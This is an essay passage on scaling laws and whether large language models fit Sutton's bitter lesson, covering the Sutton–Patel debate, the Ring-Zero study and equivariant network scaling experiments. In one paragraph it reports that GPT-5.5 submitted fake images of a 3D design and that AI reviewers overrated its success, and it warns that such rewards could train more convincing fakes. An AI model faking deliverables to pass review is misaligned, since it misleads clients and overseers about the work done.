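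Their first point has held up best. Researchers have since found that some abilities follow the loss closely and others don't, and the most reliable forecasts of test scores tend to use more than the average loss. Even after the successes of 2026, nobody can use a loss curve to predict when general intelligence will arrive. Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis were also far off, which supports the same point, since a good law for abilities would have helped forecasters anticipate the proof.

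The point about text was also largely right. Beren, who argued that the structure of natural data explains scaling laws, says that nobody now trains leading models in the Chinchilla style on ordinary web text. But Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated the alternatives to such text. In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, a model produces its own practice material and the checker rejects the mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor knew that this had worked for Go but regarded Go as an exception. The method has since worked for much of mathematics and programming too.

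The suggestion that models can do only the kinds of task in their data now looks wrong in its simple form, because no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A defender could correctly reply that the text contained many other proofs and that Alpöge's letter describes the argument as a descendant of an earlier one by Stepanov. But if "the same kind of task" includes solving the most famous open problem in mathematics, the supposed limit isn't very restrictive.

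The fourth point is harder to judge because the leading developers rarely say how large their models are. Prices for using these models have fallen a good deal since GPT-4.5, as one would expect if the pressure were real, but cheaper chips and more efficient software would also lower prices.

Their conclusion that scaling alone won't lead to general intelligence is untested, since no leading developer has relied on scaling alone. It is also as hard to refute as the hypothesis it opposes, because it doesn't specify when scaling will stop working, just as the hypothesis doesn't specify how much scale is enough. A reader who concluded from the essay that capabilities would level off by 2026 would have been badly wrong, but one who concluded that developers would need something besides more text would have been right.

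In their December 2024 essay with Ströbl, they predicted more specifically that letting models spend longer on each answer would help most with problems that have clear right answers, such as mathematics and code, and much less with tasks such as writing. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that prediction very well, but the Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because extra time and a reviewing agent seem to have helped with design work too.

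### A perfect predictor of the internet

In 2025 Beren made a different argument against relying on pretraining alone, which applies even if the loss falls as far as it can. Pretraining rewards a model for matching internet text. That text contains no examples of superhuman thinking, so a model that matched it perfectly wouldn't produce any. Beyond some point, a model that gets better at prediction is mostly learning more about the habits and errors of the people who write online.

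Before November 2026, for example, people hadn't found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a web page that began "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" almost certainly went on to give a wrong proof or a joke. A perfect predictor of web pages would therefore have continued the same way, even if it could have worked out a correct proof.

A cleverer prompt, such as one that claims to come from a textbook published in 2050, might help, but a good predictor would treat it as text from today's internet, where it would most likely appear in fiction or in a discussion of how to prompt language models. Training the model to answer questions doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model then predicts what a helpful answerer would say, and a helpful answerer in 2025 would have said that the problem was open.

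Beren takes one reply to this argument seriously. The text on the internet is evidence about the people and events that produced it, so a model might learn how people think and then combine their knowledge in ways that no single person has. Sutskever made a similar suggestion in 2023, that a model could work out what someone with far greater insight would do. Beren thinks this remains uncertain for two reasons. Many different accounts of the world could explain the same text, and a model that only reads can't run experiments to rule some of them out. And even if a model has worked out an answer, it won't output that answer unless it is a likely continuation of the text.

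I find the argument convincing as a criticism of the claim that near-perfect prediction is sufficient for superhuman ability. I find it less convincing as a forecast because, as Beren himself points out, developers aren't limited to prediction. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for succeeding at things that aren't in the data, and the quality of the judge then limits how far the model can improve. If the judge is perfect, the model can in principle keep improving well past any human example.

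Lean is a nearly perfect judge of proofs, which may be part of why mathematics advanced so quickly. Freelance work has no comparable judge. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI ones, the AI reviewers ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its design, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. A developer who used AI reviewers like these to assign rewards would risk training the next model to produce more convincing fakes.

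## Are large language models an example of the bitter lesson?

People who want to build larger language models often cite Sutton's essay in support, and Amodei treats its argument as basically the same as his own. Sutton himself is unconvinced. In a September 2025 interview, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of his lesson. He said they are clearly a way of using massive computation, but "they're also a way ...".

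Sutton was more definite about what will happen next. Adding human text keeps improving the models, which pleases their developers just as building in rules once pleased researchers. But the internet's supply of text is finite, and he expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, as the approach that was overtaken.

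Sutton uses "experience" to mean a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards. The learner does something, sees what follows and adjusts. In pretraining, a model learns what a person wrote in a given situation, and he thinks it therefore has no goal and no standard for the right thing to say. He also denies that the model predicts the world, because he sees the next token as what the model itself should say, not as what the world will do in response.

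Patel objected that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to reply and get a prediction. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised if the user says something else, because it doesn't change as a result. This describes a released model well, since its parameters stay fixed, but it fits pretraining less well. When the training text is a conversation, the tokens to predict include the other person's reply, and training adjusts the model's parameters when it gets them wrong. However, the model can't try an action of its own during pretraining and observe the result.

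### The forecast and the company

Sutton had made the forecast earlier in 2025 with David Silver, a key developer of AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality". They expect the next agents to become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience", which leaves room for some human data. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports that they expect this change because they think models will soon have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and programming.

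Models have since become much better at mathematics and programming, partly through reinforcement learning, as this forecast would suggest. But the models that improved were all first trained on human text. Sutton also told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because finding a proof is like planning with known rules, whereas a system has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

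In July 2026 Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the company's "holy grail" as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

Sutton gave a fuller answer about language models in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He called them "both a positive example and a negative example of the bitter lesson". He explained that the internet gave them enough data to make use of enormous amounts of computation, but that their reliance on human knowledge holds them back when that data runs out.

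Sutton called it "a big mistake" to generate more data with computers. Javed objected that somebody has to decide which generated data are good. To teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, a company would first need experts who knew what the right data looked like, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them. This objection rests on what the two call the *big world hypothesis*: the world is so much more complex than any agent that no dataset or simulation can prepare the agent for all of it, so it has to keep learning about the part it encounters. The argument is strong for drones and for an assistant that has to learn one client's habits, but weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker can reject bad data without an expert.

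Oak Lab's main complaint, however, is that language models stop learning when developers release them. Javed told Sequoia Capital, "We can do as much pre-training as we want. That's okay." Sutton added that there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge. This is milder than his claim to Patel a year earlier that starting with human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice.

Continuing to train a released model is hard because updating the whole network after every new example makes it lose much of what it knew, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Oak Lab proposes giving each parameter its own learning speed, which the system also learns, so that most parameters barely change when a new example arrives. The program would also keep adding new units with random starting values, so that the network doesn't run out of units for learning new concepts. The Next Web's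 *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes an early test in which a method with learned speeds found the real pattern in noisy data, while the standard training method fit the noise. The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about whether the method could compete with a language model.

Javed thinks a model would have to use such algorithms from the beginning, because it needs to learn how to learn. So Oak Lab wants to train new networks from scratch, though the training could still include human text. Javed said an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture.

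### The case for starting with text

The simplest argument against Sutton is that learning from text is still learning. Developers supply text and a general training method, and the model learns chemistry or French grammar without anyone writing that knowledge into it by hand. Some of Sutton's own remarks support this argument. He told Patel that general methods had "totally won" over systems full of human knowledge, and he mentioned language models among the gratifying results. He also told Sequoia Capital that hand-built symbolic methods had held out in language until neural networks mastered it.

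Patel mainly argues that pretraining gives reinforcement learning a place to start. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns one. Suppose the answer to a problem is one particular sequence of ten tokens, and an untrained model picks each token at random from a list of 50,257. Its chance of success is about 1 in 10⁴⁷, so in practice it would never earn a reward. A pretrained model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts earns some rewards to learn from. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025), he points out that models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody knows how to reach that level by reinforcement learning from scratch.

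Sutton replied in the interview that people could always have started with human knowledge and then switched to the scalable method, but they get locked into the first approach. He admitted that he was speculating about why. Go is a counterexample to the strong version of this claim. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and it still became superhuman. DeepMind's researchers didn't get locked in either, since they built AlphaZero without human games less than two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Patel concludes that human data isn't necessarily harmful, but that it stops helping much at a large enough scale. He adds that AlphaZero used much more computation than AlphaGo.

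He makes the same point with Sutskever's comparison of text to fossil fuel. Coal and oil will run out, but they were still necessary, because no society could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels.

Patel is less successful when he tries to remove the distinction between the two kinds of learning. He calls imitation "short horizon RL", in which each attempt is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. But pretraining provides the correct token whatever the model predicted, while reinforcement learning provides only a measure of how good the learner's own attempt was. A reinforcement learner's actions also affect its later inputs, whereas a model's predictions in pretraining don't.

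That difference helps Patel's main argument, because rewards alone carry very little information. If a model solves half its problems, a verdict of right or wrong gives it one bit per attempt. If it solves one in a thousand, it gets about 0.01 bits per attempt on average, although a single attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Sutton agrees that reward is too little to learn from. But while Patel would begin with human text, Sutton wants agents to begin by learning from everything they observe, building a model of what their actions lead to.

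Patel and Sutton also disagree about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning "a small thing" on top of trial and error, which people share with squirrels. Even if he is right about biology, machines may not have to learn in the same order, because AI developers can start with text that people have already written, and evolution had nothing like it.

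Patel concedes that language models need far too much data, depend on a supply of it that can run out, and don't learn on the job. He still expects them to reach general intelligence first, but thinks their successors will "almost certainly" be based on Sutton's vision.

### Two readings of "human knowledge"

Much of this disagreement is about what "human knowledge" means. A language model contains little human knowledge if the term covers only the rules and concepts that designers put into a system, but consists almost entirely of it if the term also covers data that people produced.

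The wording of the 2019 essay mostly favours the narrow reading. Sutton writes about researchers who try to build "their human knowledge of the domain" into their agents. His praise for deep learning in speech recognition supports this reading even more clearly. In one sentence, he says that these systems "rely even less on human knowledge" and that they learn from "huge training sets", which consisted largely of recordings that people had transcribed. If he had counted data from people as human knowledge, the speech systems would have relied on a great deal of it.

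The best evidence for the broad reading comes near the end of the essay, where Sutton asks for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A pretrained language model does contain what people have discovered. However, Sutton warns in the next sentence against "building in our discoveries", and learning something from a book is different from having a designer build it in.

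By 2026 Sutton was using the broad reading openly. When an interviewer at Sequoia Capital suggested that methods should scale with computation "rather than scaling with data", he corrected this to "rather than scaling with human input". This reading weakens his historical evidence. The deep networks that won in speech and vision learned from examples that people had transcribed or labelled. If such data count as human knowledge, the success of those networks doesn't show that methods without human knowledge win. Brooks made much the same complaint about labelled pictures in 2019. AlphaZero would then be by far the best remaining example, but it learned games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

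Sutton has a better argument that doesn't depend on the phrase. His essay recommends methods that keep improving "even as the available computation becomes very great". Pretraining on a fixed stock of text fails this test, because Hoffmann's formula predicts very little further gain once the text runs out. Patel adds, on Sutton's behalf, that most of the computation a language model uses goes into running it after release, when it learns nothing, so even a developer with plenty of computation uses much of it badly.

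Large language models are an example of the bitter lesson as Sutton stated it in 2019, at least compared with the hand-built language systems they replaced. They could later become an example of the methods that lose out, if what replaces them relies less on human knowledge and gains more from added computation. Sutton's essay can't be used to determine whether that will happen.

### A reward that became unnecessary

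In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues published *Ring-Zero*, a study of reinforcement learning at very large scale with a section called "A Bitter Lesson". They trained two language models with *zero RL*, in which a model sees no worked solutions written by people between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Both models had still learned from human data during pretraining.

The smaller model had 104 billion parameters and the larger one a trillion. In each round they made 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and the training program made the more successful attempts more likely. An attempt earned one point for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. After this first stage, the models scored as follows on American mathematics competitions:

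| Competition | 104 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 63.5% | 83.3% | 19.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 65.3% | 84.2% | 18.9 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 55.2% | 76.7% | 21.5 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 50.3% | 66.2% | 15.9 |

The larger model performed clearly better after 3,600 training steps than the smaller one did after 5,200. But the larger model uses 63 billion parameters per token, and the smaller one uses 7.4 billion. If their answers were about equally long, the larger model used roughly six times as much computation in this stage. In Tang and colleagues' results, the gap between the models is smallest on the February 2026 competition, where both scored lowest, although they write that the gap widens significantly on harder tests.

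The claim about the bitter lesson concerns how the models reasoned. The team found it had to add a hand-designed reward to encourage the smaller model to structure its reasoning clearly and check intermediate results. The trillion-parameter model did both without that reward. It numbered its steps, tried alternative approaches, and substituted answers back into the problem to test them.

The narrow reading of Sutton's lesson predicts this result, since a hint that helped a small system became unnecessary in a large one. But the evidence is thin, because Tang and colleagues mention the extra reward in a single sentence, without describing it or giving results for the smaller model with and without it. A proper test would train both models with and without the reward. It would be accurate to call the reward "redundant" if it helped the smaller model and made no difference to the larger one.

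Other hand-designed parts remained at both sizes. The team kept the reward for correct formatting because, with looser rules, the smaller model had added endless garbled text after its answers. They also chose when to give the models harder problems and longer answer limits, and they added a penalty that stopped training from collapsing. So the result supports a claim about only one heuristic rather than human design in general.

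Some of the new behaviour probably came from human writing. The larger model sometimes interrupted its reasoning to complain of a "brain fart" or to congratulate itself, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it learned this from internet forums. It may have learned to check its work from similar text. Reinforcement learning would then have made a human habit more frequent rather than creating a new one.

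The team's other measurements partly fit this explanation. Early in training, the model solved a growing share of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, so it was finding new solutions. That share then levelled off while the success rate on a single attempt kept climbing. Training was now mostly making the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Tang and colleagues go further and call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve. They didn't test this by changing the pretraining data, but if they are right, it supports Sutton's worry about starting from human text.

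Another result supports Patel. The smaller model scored 78.0% on AIME 2026 when the team trained it to imitate solutions from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, compared with 65.3% when it learned by its own trial and error. Imitation worked better at that size, although another model had to discover the solutions first.

The comparison shows what happens when a pretrained model gets larger, but it doesn't settle Sutton's question. His forecast is about a learner that doesn't depend on human text, and both models in the study began with such text. Testing more sizes of pretrained model wouldn't change that.

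### What would decide it

Sutton accepts the bitter lesson but rejects the forecast that enlarging language models will lead to general intelligence. Someone could also accept both, and expect language models to reach general intelligence first and a more general method to overtake them later. Patel's position is close to this, though he doesn't think that enlarging the models will be enough. Much of his dispute with Sutton is therefore about which system will reach general intelligence first, a separate question from the lesson's claim about which method wins in the end. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and needn't apply to the next 70.

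The clearest evidence for Sutton's forecast would be a system that learned with little or no human data and matched or passed pretrained models on a broad range of work. Breadth matters because learning from scratch has so far succeeded mainly in narrow settings. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had to be trained separately for each game. Sutton says its developers weren't trying to build one agent for all the games, but a fair comparison with language models would require one.

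The test would also need a limit on human data, set in advance. If Oak Lab built an agent that was trained on most of the internet and then kept learning on the job, its success would show that continual learning matters, but not that human text had been a poor place to start. Patel thinks developers may be able to add continual learning to existing language models, for example by letting a model decide when to train itself on what it has just seen.

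If people keep failing to build such a learner, that would count against Sutton, but how much depends on how hard they had tried. Until recently, few companies had invested much in the alternative. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, and that the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek had started another, Core Automation, with an interest in continual learning. Javed warns that results from a new approach will get worse before they get better, so a weak first system from Oak Lab would mean little. Ten years of weak systems built with budgets similar to those for language models would be much stronger evidence that general learners need human text to get started.

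## Can scaling curves test the bitter lesson?

A scaling law describes how one method's performance changes as its compute grows, but the bitter lesson compares methods. Even a curve that fits language models well can't show that a method with more built-in knowledge would have done worse. To test that, researchers have to train a general method and a specialised one on the same data and plot the same loss against compute for both. Sutton's historical cases show which program won, but the two curves can also show whether the gap between the methods is closing, and how fast.

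### Where two curves cross

Suppose a general method has a loss of 10·C^(−0.10) and a specialised one has a loss of 5·C^(−0.05), where C is compute in arbitrary units and neither curve has a floor. With one unit of compute, the specialised method has half the loss of the general one, but its loss falls more slowly as compute increases. The losses are equal when C^0.05 = 2, which gives C = 2^20, or about a million units. Beyond that point, the general method has the lower loss.

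The outcome depends on the exponents. The table shows the general method's loss divided by the specialised method's, with the starting losses still at 10 and 5.

| Compute | General curve steeper (0.10 against 0.05) | Equal slopes (0.10 for both) | Specialised curve steeper (0.10 against 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

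The curves fit Sutton's pattern only if the general method's is steeper. If the slopes are equal, the general method always needs 1,024 times as much compute to match its rival. On a graph of the difference in loss, the general method could still seem to be catching up, because the difference shrinks from 5 to about 0.6 over the range in the table. If the specialised method's curve is steeper, its lead grows with compute, so having more compute is a reason to build in more knowledge.

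A crossing point would also make it possible to estimate a date, which Sutton's essay doesn't give. A team that can afford 1,000 units of compute today would reach a million in a little over four years if its compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models. If its budget stayed fixed and only chips improved, at the recent rate of 49% a year, it would need about 17 years.

Such dates are very sensitive to the exponents. If the general method's exponent were 0.09 instead of 0.10, the crossing would move from 1 million units to 34 million, and with 0.08 it would move past 10 billion. Errors of this size are common in published scaling laws.

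The curves can also cross when their exponents are equal. Sutton says that built-in knowledge eventually *plateaus*, which would appear as a floor on the loss curve. Suppose the specialised method's loss is 5·C^(−0.10) + 0.5, because some of its assumptions are slightly wrong in ways that training cannot correct. The general method, with a loss of 10·C^(−0.10), overtakes it at 10 billion units. In small runs the extra 0.5 would be easy to miss, and the slopes would look nearly equal. An assumption that is exactly true needn't add a floor, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test problem.

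### Does a network's design change its slope?

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues compared different networks within some of the four fields they studied and found that better designs and training methods lowered the error without changing the exponent. If that were true everywhere, a specialised network would keep its advantage at every scale unless its error stopped falling. But they varied the amount of data, not compute, and only over two or three orders of magnitude. All their models were also deep networks, so none resembled the hand-written systems in Sutton's history.

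Kaplan and colleagues mainly studied the *transformer*, the network design behind most current language models, but also trained some LSTMs, an older design, for comparison. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token in its input.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the two designs improve with compute. They trained models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text and subtracted an estimated floor before fitting the curves.

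| Design | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

Four changes to the transformer since 2017 barely affected the slope, which agrees with the earlier finding. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer did affect it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and about 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

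This is direct evidence that a network's design can change the slope of its scaling curve on language, but it is weaker evidence for the bitter lesson. An LSTM does build in the assumption that text should be read in order with a limited memory, but neither design contains any grammar or facts. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues say that more extensive tuning might improve the LSTM's slope.

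They also extended the curves to the compute used in 2023, about a million times the compute at the start of their fit, and estimated that new designs and better training choices since the LSTM had made training 3,360 times more efficient. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the curve fixed at the small end, the estimate ranged from 485 to nearly 36,000 times.

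Their result implies that a method with a steeper curve may look ordinary, or even worse than its rival, in the small experiments that most researchers can afford. If so, researchers will abandon some general methods long before reaching the scale at which those methods would outperform their rivals.

### Colliding objects

A cleaner test would compare two networks that differ mainly in how much knowledge of the problem is built into them. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues at Qualcomm's AI research group ran such a test in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), using simulations of solid objects that fall and collide. A network receives the shapes and positions of three to ten objects at two moments and predicts where they will be at a third.

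The laws of motion don't depend on which way a scene faces, so rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct prediction with it. A network is *equivariant* if its design guarantees that its predictions rotate in this way. The group compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one, which has to learn the rule from examples.

They trained both on budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, without repeating any data. The fitted exponent was 0.268 (uncertainty range 0.213 to 0.284) for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 (0.212 to 0.267) for the equivariant one, so the ranges overlapped. The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary network's at every budget. This looks like the case of equal slopes, in which the initial advantage persists as compute grows.

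However, the ordinary transformer's exponent is slightly higher, so the two fitted curves would cross if extrapolated to about 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. Although the measurements span three orders of magnitude of compute, their uncertainty ranges also allow the curves never to cross, or the equivariant network to pull further ahead.

The size of the lead in practice is also uncertain. By the fitted formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss. But the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in training time. Better software might remove that inefficiency. Without such software, a team that pays for processor time might gain very little from the built-in symmetry.

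Brehmer and colleagues also tried *data augmentation*, the usual substitute for built-in symmetry, by training on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each scene. They fixed the compute at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct data. When data were scarce and the networks went through them thousands of times, augmentation made the ordinary transformer as good as the equivariant one. When there was enough data to use each example only once, so that compute was the limit, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead.

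Even the "general" network in this study had some physics built in. The group made both networks move each object as a single rigid body instead of predicting where every corner would go, because this substantially improved results in early tests. Both networks also received information about which surfaces belonged to the same object. The experiment therefore compared more built-in knowledge with less, as almost any practical experiment of this kind would.

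### Forces between atoms

In October 2025 Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reported a lead that grows with scale. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, which chemists otherwise calculate with slow quantum-mechanical methods. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces but leaves its energy unchanged. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four families of networks on 34 million samples, using each sample once.

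| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent for compute | Fall in loss with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Learns it from data | 0.142 | 48% |
| EGNN | Uses arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 69% |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed directional features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 84% |

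This is the reverse of Sutton's pattern. By the fitted formulas, even among the specialised families, eSEN starts behind GemNet-OC and overtakes it at about 10^16 operations. Sutton would expect the opposite, because eSEN treats rotation more elaborately.

The ranking held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, so inefficient use of the hardware doesn't explain it. They also tried to teach the plain network about rotation by adding five rotated copies of every molecule and penalising errors on them. This took six times as much compute and left the exponent for compute unchanged. When they used only 1% of the data and repeated it a hundred times, augmentation stopped the plain network from overfitting and restored its original slope, but didn't make it steeper.

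The four families differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC processes four atoms at a time, which may be why it scales better than EGNN. The best evidence that symmetry itself matters is a comparison within the eSEN family, whose exponent rose when the researchers gave it finer directional features and kept the rest of its design the same.

The study has other limits:

- It covers one field, in which physicists know the symmetry exactly.
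- The largest models were the largest that fitted in the memory of a single 40-gigabyte processor.
- Ordinary transformers are missing, because training became unstable when the researchers tried to enlarge them.
- The researchers set the irreducible loss near zero. Their own fits supported this, but a specialised network could still have a floor too low to show up at these sizes.

### How a defender of the lesson can reply

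A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that the runs cover too small a range. Sutton's claim is about decades of growth in computation, and the largest runs on colliding objects used a millionth of the computation of the largest language models of 2024. A critic can answer that this makes the lesson hard to refute, since a defender can always ask for a larger run. In the molecular study the gap was also growing, so a defender has to explain why the trend should reverse and why that might take a long time.

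Another reply is that the molecular study left out the transformer, the general method with the best record. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a standard language-model transformer on molecules from the same large collection, giving it only a list of atoms and their coordinates, plus the molecule's charge and spin. The transformer had a billion parameters and reached competitive accuracy on energies and forces with the same number of training operations as a 6-million-parameter eSEN. It also trained and ran faster, because chips and software suit transformers well.

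The transformer had learned much of what designers build into specialised networks. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost perfectly, with an average similarity above 0.99 out of 1. Its early layers paid most attention to nearby atoms, and that attention dropped off at around the distances those designers choose by hand.

This is a good reason to doubt that the plain network's slope of 0.142 applies to every general method. But Kreiman and colleagues compared the two designs at only one level of compute, which can't show which one improves faster. With more compute, the transformer might overtake eSEN or fall behind it. Their results do show that the transformer improves predictably as it grows, so someone could settle this by fitting a matching curve for eSEN on the same data.

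The answer may also depend on what the network predicts. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) compares a special training objective with ordinary augmentation as ways to teach a small transformer about rotation, using 1 to 4 million molecules. The special objective was clearly better for predicting forces at every dataset size, but its advantage for energies shrank as the data grew. Forces have a direction and energies don't, so it makes sense that learning about rotation from examples alone is harder for forces.

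Defenders can also point to protein folding. Brehmer and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3, a 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, uses a network without built-in rotational symmetry. Its developers relied on augmentation instead. A leading system can therefore do without the symmetry, but this example doesn't show how an equivariant network with the same data and budget would have scaled.

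Other protein researchers have moved in the opposite direction. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes models that at first read proteins only as strings of letters. Their developers later added information about three-dimensional structure because the letters weren't enough. Researchers working on chemistry and tabular data made similar changes. These cases are evidence that built-in structure is still useful at current scales. They aren't evidence that it changes the slope of a scaling curve, because developers would have made the same decisions if it gave only a fixed advantage.

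The defender's best argument is that symmetry is an unusual kind of knowledge. The rule that space has no preferred direction applies to every molecule and every falling object, and it is exactly true for these tasks, whereas Deep Blue's rule about rooks and pawns was a rough guide to one game. A result about symmetry is therefore weak evidence about the hand-written rules that lost in most of Sutton's examples.

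That is a fair point about the evidence, but Sutton can't easily use it, because he advised researchers to leave symmetries out. A defender who accepts the molecular results has to narrow the lesson to knowledge that is approximate or hard to state, much as Rezende suggested. The lesson would then not apply to Cranmer's problems in particle physics either.

Image recognition fits the narrower version, because the assumptions behind convolution are only approximately true of pictures. The Vision Transformer of 2020 followed Sutton's pattern. According to lydianottingham's *the bitter lesson six years on*, it dropped convolution and outperformed convolutional networks once its developers trained it on more than 300 million images.

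Perhaps exact knowledge keeps its advantage as compute grows, while approximate knowledge loses it. The worked example with a floor gives a reason to expect this, because only a wrong assumption necessarily leaves an error that training can't remove. But a handful of cases from three or four fields is weak evidence for a rule, and the explanation came after the results.

### The comparisons nobody has run

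The argument matters most in language, but language has the least evidence of this kind. Rezaee found no studies that scaled up both a language-based model and a specialised model designed for the same structured data, such as a graph or a table, and measured the gap between them. The review may have missed some, since its main database search recovered only 86% of the papers already known to be relevant. Still, the literature contains hundreds of scaling curves but few pairs that could test Sutton's claim.

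The review also warns against assuming that the gap between two curves changes steadily. It cites work by Tay and colleagues in which the design that scaled best depended on model size. Two curves could then cross more than once, and a comparison over a narrow range could support either side.

Rezaee proposes an experiment with artificial tasks whose rules the researchers write. They would make the rules increasingly complex while keeping the amount of data fixed, and compare a specialised network with a language model that receives the rules as instructions or worked examples. This would show what kinds of structure a language model struggles to pick up. Because the experiment keeps scale fixed, it wouldn't show whether a larger model would catch up.

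Testing the bitter lesson itself would require matched pairs of curves in several fields, each covering many orders of magnitude of compute. Three orders of magnitude are too few. In the first example above, the general method eventually wins, but each tenfold increase in compute narrows the ratio between the losses by only 11%, so modest errors in a few runs could hide the trend. Each pair would need the same data, equally careful tuning, and results plotted against both operations and training time. Researchers would also have to estimate a separate floor for each method, because Sutton predicts that the specialised method will plateau.

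At least one of the fields should be language, with a specialised model that builds in something linguists believe, such as the way phrases nest inside one another. Grammatical rules have exceptions, so if the distinction between exact and approximate knowledge is right, the general model should overtake the specialised one at some point. In a field with an exact symmetry, the specialised model should stay ahead. Researchers could fit both pairs of curves to small runs, publish where they expect each pair to cross, if at all, and then pay for the larger runs. The expensive part would be the full-scale training of the method they expect to lose, which a company building a product has little reason to do.
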